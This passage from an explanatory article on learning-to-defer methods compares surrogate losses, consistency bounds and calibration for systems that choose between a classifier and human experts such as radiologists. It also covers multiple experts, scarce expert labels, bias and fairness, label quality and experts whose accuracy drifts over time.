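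In the 1,000-case simulation, the system trained with the new loss got 17.8% of new cases wrong, which was better than the earlier training methods but much worse than the exact method.

### A loss with both properties

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was consistent, and they left open the problem of finding a loss that was both consistent and realizable H-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, solved this with a family of losses. The simplest drops the logarithm:

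1 − u(y) − e × u(defer).

On an image whose answers have probabilities p₁ to p_K, the average of this loss is 1 − (p₁u₁ + … + p_Ku_K) − q × u(defer). This is the error rate of a system that picks each option with probability equal to its output. It is lowest when all the output is on the option most likely to be right, so the loss is consistent. In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and a radiologist who is right 75% of the time, putting all the output on deferral gives a loss of 0.25, which is the system's error rate. The loss also passes the realizable test, for much the same reason as the logarithmic one, and it works with any cost of deferral between 0 and 1.

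This surrogate loss stays close to the error count, so it shares some of its flatness. When the network gives the right options almost no weight, a small adjustment barely changes the loss, so a confidently wrong network learns slowly.

Mao and colleagues (2024) also conclude that Mozannar and colleagues' logarithmic loss, another member of the family, is consistent when the cost of deferral is the expert's error. A simple case seems to contradict this. Suppose 60% of images with a certain appearance show pneumonia and the radiologist answers "pneumonia" on all of them. The average loss is

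−0.6 × log [u(pneumonia) + u(defer)] − 0.4 × log u(no pneumonia).

This is lowest whenever u(no pneumonia) is 0.4 and the other two outputs add up to 0.6. If those two are 0.3 each, the largest output is "no pneumonia", and the system gets 60% of these images wrong when it could have got only 40% wrong. The loss is just as low when they are 0.6 and 0, which gives the right decision, so minimising it does not guarantee that decision. The version without the logarithm avoids this problem because, at its minimum, the output for "no pneumonia" is zero. A single loss can therefore have both properties, even if the logarithmic one does not.

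### How much error a nearly minimised loss can leave

Both properties concern the exact minimum of a loss, which training rarely reaches. An *H-consistency bound* limits the *excess error* of systems that fall short of that minimum. Excess error is how far a system's error rate is above that of the best system in the class, and the limit depends on how far the system's surrogate loss is above the lowest in the class.

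*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves such bounds for a group of losses that includes the Mozannar–Sontag loss. With one expert, and a model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, the excess error is at most about 2.8 times the square root of the excess loss. For this bound to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best, training would have to bring the loss within about 0.00001 of its minimum.

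For the 2024 loss without the logarithm, the excess error is at most the excess loss multiplied by one more than the number of possible answers. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.01 therefore requires an excess loss of no more than about 0.003 with two answers and about 0.00001 with 1,000. These are worst-case limits, and a typical system may have a much smaller excess error.

For less flexible models, each side of the bound has an extra term, the *minimizability gap*. This is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single function in the class can reach and the lowest average loss possible if the designer could choose a different function for each case. If the surrogate's gap is large, the bound allows a large excess error even when training finds the exact minimum of the surrogate loss.

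In ordinary classification, the gap disappears for common losses when the class contains a perfect classifier, so an H-consistency bound guarantees that minimizing the loss finds a perfect classifier. Mao and colleagues (2024) point out that this guarantee does not carry over to deferral. The Mozannar–Sontag loss has an H-consistency bound but still fails the realizable test. In the four-group example, minimizing the loss on group 1 requires an even split between A and "defer", which prevents the output for A from responding to group 3.

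### Several experts

If a hospital has several radiologists with different strengths, the system also has to choose among them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the logarithm-free loss to this case and proved that it keeps both properties and has an H-consistency bound. The multiplier in the bound is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts, so the guarantee weakens as experts are added.

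They also covered systems in which the classifier is already trained and the designer trains only the rejector. With one classifier and one human, their loss for the rejector has all three guarantees. With more humans, the proofs assume that at most one of the available decision-makers, including the classifier, is right on any case. That is unrealistic for a panel of competent radiologists, who will usually agree. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) gives consistency bounds for systems that learn while the available experts change.

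Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the mixture-of-Gaussians experiment with two simulated experts and a perfect straight-line solution. Systems trained with their losses approached 100% accuracy as the training set grew. Systems trained with either of two earlier losses, which are consistent but not realizable H-consistent, did not get close to 100%.

### Tests where no perfect pair is known

In most real work, the machine and the expert will both get some of the same cases wrong, so no perfect pair exists. Mao and colleagues (2024) compared losses on three datasets with human answers recorded in advance, by people who were not working with a deferring system. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, averaged over three runs, with coverage in brackets.

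| Task | Mozannar–Sontag loss | Mozannar and colleagues' loss | Loss without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91.6% (45%) | 91.8% (55%) | 92.0% (53%) |
| Reoffending | 66.3% (55%) | 66.0% (70%) | 66.8% (55%) |
| Everyday objects | 96.3% (64%) | 96.6% (67%) | 96.6% (77%) |

The losses differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and on the reoffending task, results for a single loss varied between runs by about that much or more. Coverage differed more. On the everyday-objects task, the model trained with the loss without the logarithm sent 23% of the images to people, compared with 36% for the model trained with the Mozannar–Sontag loss.

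Mozannar and colleagues' own tests on recorded human answers also gave mixed results. They added some ordinary log loss to their loss, which helps complex models learn from limited data but gives up the realizable guarantee. This version beat the Mozannar–Sontag loss on eight of the nine tasks in their summary, usually by about one percentage point or less. But a simple threshold on the classifier's confidence, which ignores how good the expert is on each case, beat it on five of the nine. On two further chest X-ray tasks, no method did better than the human alone. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying confidence comparison first because it is simple and often performs well.

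Mao and colleagues (2025) say that their losses match but do not beat earlier ones when no perfect solution exists. They tested this on four image collections, using two simulated experts who each knew a different 30% of the classes. On all four, their one-stage loss gave higher accuracy than the better of two earlier losses, by less than half a percentage point.

On photographs of house numbers, however, the system deferred 73% of images and reached 96.1% accuracy. Systems trained with the two earlier losses deferred only 21% and 35% of images and reached 95.8% and 95.9%. None of these losses penalized consulting an expert, so training did not discourage the extra deferrals. If the experts were people, the new system would give them at least twice as much work for almost no gain in accuracy.

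## Why consistent training can still give a poor rule

Consistency describes only the exact minimum of a loss, which real training rarely reaches. When training stops short of that minimum, some consistent losses produce much worse systems than others.

### Estimates above 100%

With the loss that treats deferral as an extra class, the best output for deferral is q/(1 + q). The estimate of the expert's accuracy is therefore

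q = u(defer) / (1 − u(defer)).

The network's output for deferring to the expert should be one half when the expert is always right, and never higher. But the network's outputs only have to be positive and add up to 1, so this one can exceed one half. If it reaches 0.55, the formula for the expert's accuracy gives 0.55/0.45, or 122%.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that a system's estimate of an expert's accuracy is often above 100%. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten categories and 20% on the rest. The system's estimate was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images.

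Verma and Nalisnick then capped those estimates at 100% and measured an *expected calibration error* of 7.58%. This error is the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy among cases with similar estimates. Capping helps little because 100% is still far too high for an expert who is at most 75% accurate on any category.

An impossible estimate may not change the decision, because the system only picks the option with the largest output. The error matters when someone uses the estimate itself, for example to weigh the expected gain from a consultation against its price.

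Verma and Nalisnick's alternative is a *one-vs-all* loss, which replaces the shared outputs with separate yes-or-no questions. For a chest X-ray these are "Is it pneumonia?", "Is it no pneumonia?" and "Would the radiologist be right?" Each output s lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. If y is the right answer and e is 1 when the expert was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

−log s(y) − [sum of log(1 − s(k)) over the wrong answers k] − e × log s(defer) − (1 − e) × log(1 − s(defer)).

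The last two terms are lowest on average when s(defer) equals q, so the designer can read the estimate directly from s(defer). Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too. In the CIFAR-10 test, it cut the calibration error to 3.01%. The drawback is that the probabilities of the possible answers need not add up to 1, so a network could give pneumonia 70% and no pneumonia 60%.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proved that symmetry in the loss causes these results, which had seemed to count against the *softmax*, the function that turns a network's scores into positive outputs that add up to 1. A symmetric loss treats deferral as interchangeable with the answers, even though the probabilities of the answers must add up to 1 and the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1. The paper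 showed that every consistent symmetric loss of this type allows estimates above 100%, with or without a softmax.

Their *asymmetric softmax* handles the expert separately. The network gives each option a positive weight. An answer's probability is its share of the answers' total weight, and the estimate of the expert's accuracy is

weight of deferral / (weight of deferral + total weight of the answers − largest weight of any answer).

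Suppose the weights are 6 for pneumonia, 4 for no pneumonia and 12 for deferral. The two answers then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the radiologist's estimated accuracy is 12/(12 + 10 − 6) = 0.75. If deferral had the same weight as pneumonia, 6, the radiologist's estimated accuracy would be 6/10 = 0.6, the same as the probability of pneumonia. The subtraction ensures this match, so the option with the largest weight always has the highest estimated chance of being right.

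Cao and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs. With a simulated expert who was 75% accurate on 60 of the categories, the calibration error was 18.7% for the original loss, 6.1% for one-vs-all and 5.6% for the asymmetric softmax. On ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs with recorded human answers, the errors were 22.9%, 11.6% and 8.1%.

Symmetry does not explain all of these differences. Cao and colleagues also tried a symmetric one-vs-all loss with its estimates capped at 100%. Its calibration error on ImageNet-16H was 11.7%, almost the same as the asymmetric version's.

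### A classifier that learns too little

Joint training can also weaken the classifier. When the loss rewards deferral, the deferral option takes some of the probability that would otherwise go to the possible answers. In the earlier example with a radiologist who was right 75% of the time, this shrank the gap between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" from 20 percentage points to about 11. A smaller gap makes a network trained on limited data more likely to rank the two answers wrongly.

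In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the gap can shrink much further when each deferral carries a fixed penalty c. The largest penalty is then 1 + c, for deferring to an expert who is wrong. The extra-class method subtracts each option's penalty from this maximum, which gives the right answer a weight of 1 + c and every wrong answer a weight of c instead of 0. Training therefore rewards wrong answers a little on every case, an effect known as *label smoothing*.

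Suppose c is 0.1, the right answer is certain and the expert is always wrong. With two answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives 92% to the right one and 8% to the wrong one. With 100 answers, the right one gets 10% and each of the others gets 0.9%. The right answer still has the largest output, so the loss remains consistent, but its lead over each wrong answer falls from 83 percentage points to nine. Mozannar and Sontag's original version sets the largest penalty case by case, which removes the smoothing in cases where the expert was right but not in cases where the expert was wrong.

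Narasimhan and colleagues saw this *underfitting* on CIFAR-100, where a small network could defer to a larger one. As the penalty for deferring rose, the small network became less accurate even on its training images.

They proposed two *post-hoc* remedies, which fit the deferral rule after training the classifier. In one, the designer trains the classifier with c set to 0, freezes it and then trains only the deferral score. Each case the classifier got wrong pushes this score up with a weight of 1. Every case also pushes it down with a weight of c, plus 1 if the expert was wrong. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20 of 100 similar images, the radiologist is wrong on 15 and c is 0.10. The upward weights total 20 and the downward weights total 15 + 10 = 25, so the system keeps these images, as the best rule requires. Because c is used only in the second stage, it cannot smooth the classifier's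 labels.

The other remedy is confidence comparison with a price, where one network estimates both p and q. A hospital can then change the price without retraining.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared the methods on three image collections. The expert was a network trained on only some of the categories. Both remedies beat joint training at most levels of deferral, especially when few cases went to the expert. When the penalty for deferring was high, the jointly trained systems were less accurate than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. On images, comparing the two estimates worked slightly better than training a separate rejector, but the trained rejector did better in a synthetic test with linear models, which estimate probabilities poorly. Both remedies still depend on a good first classifier, since its errors carry over to the final system.

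### More experts, weaker training

In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended the original loss and the one-vs-all loss to several experts and proved both extensions consistent. The extended original loss has a separate output for each expert and, on each training case, gives a reward for every expert who was right.

Suppose the hospital adds two more radiologists with the same 75% accuracy as the first. The best decision does not change, but the best outputs do. Each option's probability of being right is now divided by 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25 instead of 1.75:

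| Option | One radiologist | Three radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.343 | 0.185 |
| No pneumonia | 0.229 | 0.123 |
| Each radiologist | 0.429 | 0.231 |

The gap between the two answers falls to about six percentage points. With 20 such radiologists it would be just over one point.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *When More Experts Hurt*. They added simulated experts in different dog breeds to a system that classified ImageNet photographs. A perfect rule could only improve as experts were added, but the trained system's error rate rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with 20. With the one-vs-all loss, it rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. Dividing the outputs can't explain that larger rise, because the best one-vs-all outputs are the true probabilities however many experts there are.

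The pattern also appeared with recorded human answers. On MiceBone, an image collection labelled by several people, going from two experts to eight raised the original loss's error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% and cut coverage from 61% to 44%. With a change like this, the hospital in the example would pay for more consultations and get more errors.

Montreuil and colleagues found that the original loss counts a case once for the right answer and once more for each expert who was right. If six of eight experts were right, the case has seven times its ordinary weight in the updates. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects cases where the choice between keeping the decision and deferring is close.

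A test of this used synthetic data with 24 experts of decreasing quality. The weaker experts were right only when the stronger ones were, so adding them never changed the best decision. The system trained with the original loss reached 64.6% accuracy, while one trained with another loss reached 99.3% on the same data.

### Rewarding only one expert

Liu and colleagues' repair rewards at most one expert per case: the one with the largest current output among those who were right. The outputs are then divided by 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, a sum that never exceeds 2. On the dog-breed task, the error rate with 20 experts fell from 48.0% to 41.3%. On MiceBone with eight experts, it fell from 16.7% to 13.4%, while coverage rose from 44% to 61%.

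The repaired loss is consistent if each case has a single best expert, and if adding that expert to any group of the others raises the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding a different expert would.

Montreuil and colleagues found that this *winner-take-all* approach can suppress good experts. An expert who was right but not picked gets no reward, and because the outputs share a fixed total, training pushes that expert's output down. They constructed a problem with a generalist and a specialist, in which the specialist was the best choice on 15% of cases. On every 100 of those cases, the two experts did as follows on average:

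| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist right | 55 | 5 |
| Generalist wrong | 20 | 20 |

The specialist is right on 75 cases and the generalist on 60. But if the generalist's output is ahead when training reaches these cases, the generalist is rewarded for all 60 and the specialist only for the 20 that the generalist got wrong, which keeps the generalist ahead. If the specialist were ahead, it would be rewarded for 75 cases and the generalist for 5.

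The average loss is about 2.10 with the specialist ahead and 2.36 with the generalist ahead, so the exact minimum has the specialist ahead, as consistency requires. But from the best point with the generalist ahead, every small step raises the loss, so training can get stuck there. In all five of Montreuil and colleagues' runs, the trained system never chose the specialist on the rare cases. Systems trained with the one-vs-all loss or the asymmetric softmax chose the specialist about 99% of the time.

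### Separate heads

Montreuil and colleagues' own loss gives the classifier and each expert a separate *head*, or final layer. The classifier's head uses an ordinary softmax over the answers, with outputs p. Each expert j has a yes-or-no output s(j) for whether that expert will be right. With J experts, the loss is

−log p(y) − (λ/J) × [sum over experts of e(j) × log s(j) + (1 − e(j)) × log(1 − s(j))],

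where e(j) is 1 if expert j was right and 0 if not, and λ is the total weight on the experts. The system defers to the expert with the largest s(j) if that is larger than the largest p. With one expert and λ = 1, this is the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used to estimate p and q when deferral was free.

An expert's output now depends only on that expert's record, so it doesn't fall when another expert is also right. The experts also don't affect the updates to the classifier's outputs.

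Montreuil and colleagues proved that the system's excess error is at most

max{2√2, √(2J/λ)} × √(excess loss).

If each expert's weight, λ/J, is at least 1/4, the multiplier is 2√2, or about 2.83, for any number of experts. If λ stays at 1, the multiplier reaches 8 with 32 experts. Even with a constant multiplier, the bound can loosen as experts are added, because each new expert with a fixed weight adds a term to the loss. If all the estimates are equally inaccurate, the experts' part of the excess loss grows in proportion to their number.

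They compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with up to 32 simulated experts. The best expert was right 70% of the time, and each one after it was one percentage point less accurate than the last. The table also includes the logarithm-free loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong extended to several experts in 2025.

| Training method | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier's accuracy on all images, 32 experts | Coverage, 32 experts |
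|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 96% |
| Ordinary classifier, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 100% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 80% |
| Winner-take-all | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% | 64% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 48% |
| Original loss | 81.5% | 71.2% | 87.2% | 31% |
| Logarithm-free loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 0% |

Only the system with separate heads beat a classifier that never deferred, and only by about one point. The asymmetric softmax had done well with one expert, but here its classifier lost much of its accuracy. Its estimate for each expert also depends on the answers' weights, so errors in the estimates for many experts disturb the classifier's training. The logarithm-free loss led the network to defer every image. It had worked well in its designers' tests with two experts, so its failure here may depend on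 the number of experts or the training settings.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards separate heads. Montreuil and colleagues tuned the weight on the experts only for their own loss, and the accuracies come from the same validation images they used for tuning. One-vs-all also gives each expert an independent output, so its lower score could come from the untuned weight as well as from its lack of a softmax.

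The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10H, which contains human annotators' labels for the CIFAR-10 test images. With 20 annotators, accuracy was 96.1% for separate heads, 95.6% for one-vs-all, 95.3% for winner-take-all and 95.1% for the original loss, compared with 88.8% for the classifier alone. Montreuil and colleagues filled in a statistical guess wherever an annotator had not labelled an image. Annotators could be included after labelling as few as 200 of the 10,000 images, so guesses may make up a large share of the data.

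On Covertype, a task of predicting forest type from map data, the experts were five trained models. Separate heads reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for winner-take-all and 92.9% for an ordinary classifier. But the classifier inside the separate-heads system was right on 94.1% of cases when it answered them all. Deferring 29% of cases therefore lowered the system's accuracy, though the system still beat the ordinary classifier. The classifier inside the system probably did better than the ordinary one because it shared layers with the expert heads, and those layers also learned from the experts' records.

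### What to check besides system accuracy

System accuracy can be high even when the classifier has failed, because good experts make up for it. On CIFAR-10H with 20 annotators, the asymmetric softmax system was right on 94.9% of images. But it left only 0.2% of them to its classifier and sent the rest to humans, and the classifier would have averaged 47% accuracy on the full set. A hospital with such a system would have almost no automation, and no usable fallback if its radiologists were away.

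A practitioner should therefore check the calibration of both p and q. Suppose the radiologist is right on 85% of certain images and the system estimates this correctly, but the classifier's confidence is 90% when it is right on only 80%. The system will then keep images that it should defer. Designers can often correct a classifier's overconfidence with a simple adjustment fitted to held-out cases, but Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general adjustment of this kind for the original loss's estimate of the expert. Either check holds only while the cases and experts resemble those in the test.

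The other thing to measure is accuracy at each level of coverage, including full coverage, where the machine decides every case. The practitioner ranks test cases by q − p, the estimated advantage of deferring, and records the system's accuracy as the permitted share of deferrals rises from zero. On Covertype, this would have shown that the separate-heads system was more accurate with no deferral than at the deferral rate set by its own rule.

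Cao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CIFAR-100, with a simulated expert who was 94% accurate on 60 of the categories:

| Loss | Error rate, no limit on deferral | Coverage, no limit | Error rate, at most 10% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.7% | 40% | 59.4% |
| One-vs-all | 19.6% | 70% | 31.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 19.3% | 85% | 22.9% |

The system trained with the original loss has a slightly lower error rate than the others when there is no limit on how many images the expert can take, but it achieves that rate by sending the expert 60% of them. If a staff shortage meant the expert could take only 10%, its error rate would more than triple, while the asymmetric softmax system's would rise by less than four percentage points.

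## Experts who are wrong, biased or changing

Every method so far estimates q(x), the expert's chance of being right on a case, from their past answers. Most experiments had an expert's answer for every training case, often because the expert was simulated. A radiologist who has just joined a hospital has no past answers there, and few hospitals could pay them to label thousands of images before the system is put into use.

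### Estimating accuracy from few answers

Overall accuracy is quick to measure but hides differences between types of case. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical annotator from the human answers in CIFAR-10H. This annotator was right on 95.2% of images overall, but on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. In a sample of 100 images, ten from each category, this annotator would make about one mistake on cats and probably none on horses, which is too small a difference to show that the annotator is less accurate on cats.

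Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, stretched a small sample by also using images that the expert had not labelled. Their method has three steps:

1. A network learns the task from the known right answers. This gives each image a numerical description, and similar images get similar descriptions.
2. A small model learns to predict from the description whether the expert will be right. It trains on the few images the expert has labelled and on its own confident predictions for the others, which it has to reproduce on distorted copies of the same images.
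3. The method fills in the missing expert answers. Where the small model predicts success, it enters the right answer, and elsewhere it enters a wrong answer at random.

Any learning-to-defer method can then train on the completed records. Hemmer and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays that a real radiologist had checked for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung). With 12 of the radiologist's answers, three deferral methods reached about 99% of the accuracy they had with all the answers, and were more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone.

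Hemmer and colleagues scored the small model on how many of its predicted successes were real and how many real successes it found. Their main version scored about 92% with 500 answers and slightly more with 12. But if a radiologist is right 90% of the time, a model that predicts success on every image also scores about 92%, so these scores do not show that 12 answers reveal where a radiologist is weak.

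Filled-in answers also aren't marked as uncertain, so a bad guess counts as much as a real answer in later training. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) keeps the missing answers as probabilities. Training alternates between two steps. The first uses the current models of the experts to estimate how likely each possible missing answer is and which decision-maker should take the case. The second retrains the models on the recorded answers and these estimates, so a guess with a 60% probability gets 60% of the weight of a recorded answer.

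Each method's score is the area under its curve of accuracy against coverage, roughly its average accuracy over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, with two simulated experts and 70% of their answers missing, the probabilistic method scored 71.2. The better of two fill-in methods scored 66.5, and a method that used only recorded answers scored 67.7. With no answers missing, the score was 75.4. On tissue images with two human annotators and 70% of answers missing, the probabilistic method's lead was smaller, at 88.4 against 87.1.

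On MiceBone, with eight human annotators, the method that used only recorded answers scored higher with 70% of them missing (81.3) than with complete records (79.6). Nguyen and colleagues explain that some annotators' accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete records, the system favoured the annotator who was most accurate on the training images, but with fewer records it happened to favour another who did better on the test images. More data about a person helps only if their past accuracy carries over to new cases.

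Both studies chose the labelled cases at random. Leitão and colleagues noted that deployed systems mostly have records for the hard cases they sent to people. A model of the expert fitted to those records may be wrong about easy cases, so a deferring system can't simply retrain on the records it collects in use.

### Experts the system has never met

When a hospital's radiologists change from shift to shift, a system that adjusts to whoever is on duty can be more accurate than one trained for the average radiologist. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of certain images, one radiologist on 95% and another on 65%, and each radiologist works half the shifts. The radiologists average 80%, so a system trained for the average radiologist classifies every image itself and is right 85% of the time. A system that adjusts to whoever is on duty defers to the better radiologist and classifies the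 images itself on the other shifts, so it is right 90% of the time.

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, proved that the best rule is to defer to expert E when q(x, E), that person's chance of being right, is at least p(x). They also proved that versions of the extra-class loss and the one-vs-all loss are consistent for this problem.

To estimate q(x, E) for a new person, the system needs a *context set*, a small collection of cases with that person's answers and the right ones. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could provide one by diagnosing a few old images before a shift. The system can then take a model of the average expert and briefly train it further on the context set. Alternatively, a network can turn each example into a list of numbers and average the lists into a description of the expert, which the rejector uses as an extra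 input. A refinement gives more weight to examples that resemble the current case, so an expert who is poor overall can still receive the cases they are good at.

Tailor and colleagues trained their models with ten simulated experts and then replaced five of them with new ones. The context sets held 50 images for everyday objects and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. Both ways of adapting beat training for the average expert when the experts had different strengths, but the advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. The network-based version did best. The new experts came from the same simulated population as the old ones, so these results are little evidence of how well either method would work with a temporary radiologist who trained under a different system.

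In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) use a description of each expert first to generate missing training answers and later to adapt to new experts.

### Random error, bias and shared error

Two radiologists with the same accuracy can err in different ways. *Random error* is a slip that could happen on any image. It lowers q(x) by a similar amount everywhere, so the system should defer less often, but the ranking of cases by how much they benefit from deferral barely changes. A second reading may catch the slip.

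*Systematic bias* recurs in a recognisable group of cases, as when a radiologist often misses pneumonia in younger patients. A second reading by the same person will probably repeat the mistake. But because the errors follow a pattern, a rejector can learn to keep those cases with the model, provided that its input reveals the group and the training labels are right. In tasks with many possible answers, Hemmer and colleagues' method would lose part of such a pattern, such as a habit of mistaking one disease for another, because it enters wrong answers at random.

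*Shared error* is expert error on cases that the machine also gets wrong. Suppose the machine and the radiologist each misread 100 of 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, both misread about ten images, and a perfect rejector could get the other 990 right. If they misread the same 100 images, no rejector can get more than 900 right. Improving the estimate of q(x) doesn't help with these cases, which need a different expert or new information, such as a blood test.

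### How a good average can hide a biased expert

A rule that maximises average accuracy can send a whole group of patients to someone who is biased against them. Suppose 800 images come from group A and 200 from group B, and the rejector's input does not reveal the group.

| Who decides | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all | 80% | 80% | 80% |
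| Radiologist decides all | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Radiologist decides A, machine decides B | 90% | 80% | 88% |

Without the group as an input, the rejector can use only the radiologist's 84% accuracy across these images, so it defers them all. Overall accuracy rises by four points, but accuracy for group B falls by 20. With the group as an input, the rejector would not defer group B's images, and the system would be both more accurate and fairer. Removing age or race from the input, which may look like a safeguard, can therefore prevent the system from detecting the expert's bias.

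A deferral rule that knows each person's group can still widen the gap between groups if it is chosen for accuracy, because accuracy counts wrongful flags and misses alike. Suppose half the defendants in each of two equally large groups will reoffend. In both groups, the machine wrongly flags 20% of those who will not reoffend and misses 20% of those who will. A judge makes each of these errors 10% of the time in group A, but in group B wrongly flags 32% and misses 4%. The judge is right on 90% of group A and 82% of group B, and the machine is right on 80% of both, so the most accurate rule defers every case to the judge. The gap between the groups' wrongful flag rates is then 22 percentage points, compared with zero if the machine decided every case.

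Madras and colleagues added a penalty for such gaps to the training objective. The penalty is the average of the groups' differences in wrongful flags and in misses, multiplied by a weight. The designer chooses the weight according to how many extra errors they would accept to narrow the gap. In the example, deferring everyone's cases gives an error rate of 14% and an average gap of 14 points. Deferring only group A's gives 15% and 10 points, and deferring nobody's gives 20% and no gap. With a weight above 0.25, the system should keep group B's cases. Above 0.5, it should keep everyone's, which removes the gap by making decisions about group A worse.

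They tested the penalty on records of defendants, with race as the protected attribute, and on health insurance records, with age. One simulated decision-maker was accurate but trained without regard to fairness, and another was a network rewarded for treating the groups differently. With both, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a plain reject option. With the biased decision-maker, the system deferred at different rates for the two groups and also adjusted how much it deferred overall. In another test, with an expert who was unreliable on some groups, the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst-served subgroup.

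These results show that the method can work around a bias when the designer knows each person's group and has reliable labels. The experts were not very realistic, because the simulated judge's extra information was whether the defendant went on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know in advance.

Filling in experts' missing answers from the few they gave may also affect groups unequally. Hemmer and colleagues compared systems trained on filled-in answers with systems trained on complete ones. With filled-in answers, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank by 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points for two deferral methods and grew by 0.3 for the third. They found no evidence that filling in answers systematically increases bias, but differences between age groups grew with all three methods, by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

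### When the labels come from the same people

All of these remedies need correct answers that don't come from the expert. In many hospitals, the only label for an old X-ray is a radiologist's report. Suppose 60 of 200 patients in group B have pneumonia, and the radiologists miss 20 of them. If their reports serve as the correct answers, the radiologists appear to be right on all 200 images. A classifier that was actually right on all 200 would appear to be wrong on the 20 missed cases, and so only 90% accurate. The rule would defer to the radiologists, even though they are actually right on only 90% of the images.

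A classifier trained on those reports would learn the radiologists' bias and miss many of the same patients. The classifier and the radiologists would then agree with each other and with the labels, even when both were wrong. A larger dataset, a consistent loss or a calibration test would not reveal the problem, because each relies on the labels being correct. Mou and colleagues, who used a hate-speech dataset for one of their three tasks, warn that a deferral system may inherit the known biases in its labels.

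Labels based on later events can be incomplete in a different way. Leitão and colleagues discuss *selective labels*, where the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A court can observe a rearrest on bail only if it has released the defendant, and a shop that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent. If a judge detains too many people from one group, the records contain no outcomes that would show those detentions were mistaken.

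Better labels can come from laboratory tests, follow-up of every patient, or a panel of experts. The chest X-ray data Hemmer and colleagues used had labels from a panel of three radiologists. A panel removes many individual mistakes but not a bias its members share. If the radiologist under study also sits on the panel, their errors may look rarer than they are.

### Experts whose accuracy drifts

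Even an accurate estimate of q(x) goes out of date if the person changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. Among 2,571 CIFAR-10H annotators, Mou and colleagues found only 18, about 0.7%, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their session. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

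Let q_t(x) be the expert's chance of being right on case x at time t. If the cases themselves do not change, the best rule is to defer when

q_t(x) ≥ p(x).

A change in an expert's accuracy matters only when it changes whether the expert or the model is more accurate. Suppose a classifier is right on 88% of certain images, while a radiologist is right on 94% in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. A fixed rule based on the radiologist's average of 87% would give every image to the classifier. A rule based on the time of day would give the morning images to the radiologist and the afternoon images to the classifier, raising average accuracy from 88% to 91%. If the radiologist's accuracy fell only to 90% in the afternoon, both rules would give every image to the radiologist.

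Mou and colleagues built two systems that track the expert's performance over time. The simpler one has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence of cases, such as the tenth image of a session. The other uses a *recurrent network*, which carries a numerical summary from each case to the next. For each case, its rejector receives the image's features, this summary and whether the expert's most recently checked answer was right. It receives the expert's result on every case during training, but in use it gets a result only when it defers and otherwise reuses the last one. They proved that the losses for both systems are consistent, assuming for the recurrent one that the network is flexible enough.

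Mou and colleagues used simulated experts in their main experiments. For CIFAR-10, they took the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy fell sharply during the session. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of 200 images and then deteriorated. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. Annotator 54 declined more mildly in the second half. Mou and colleagues compressed each curve to 50 steps and simulated an expert whose chance of being right depended only on the step, not on the image.

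| Simulated expert | System that ignores time | Recurrent system | Recurrent system, no feedback on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

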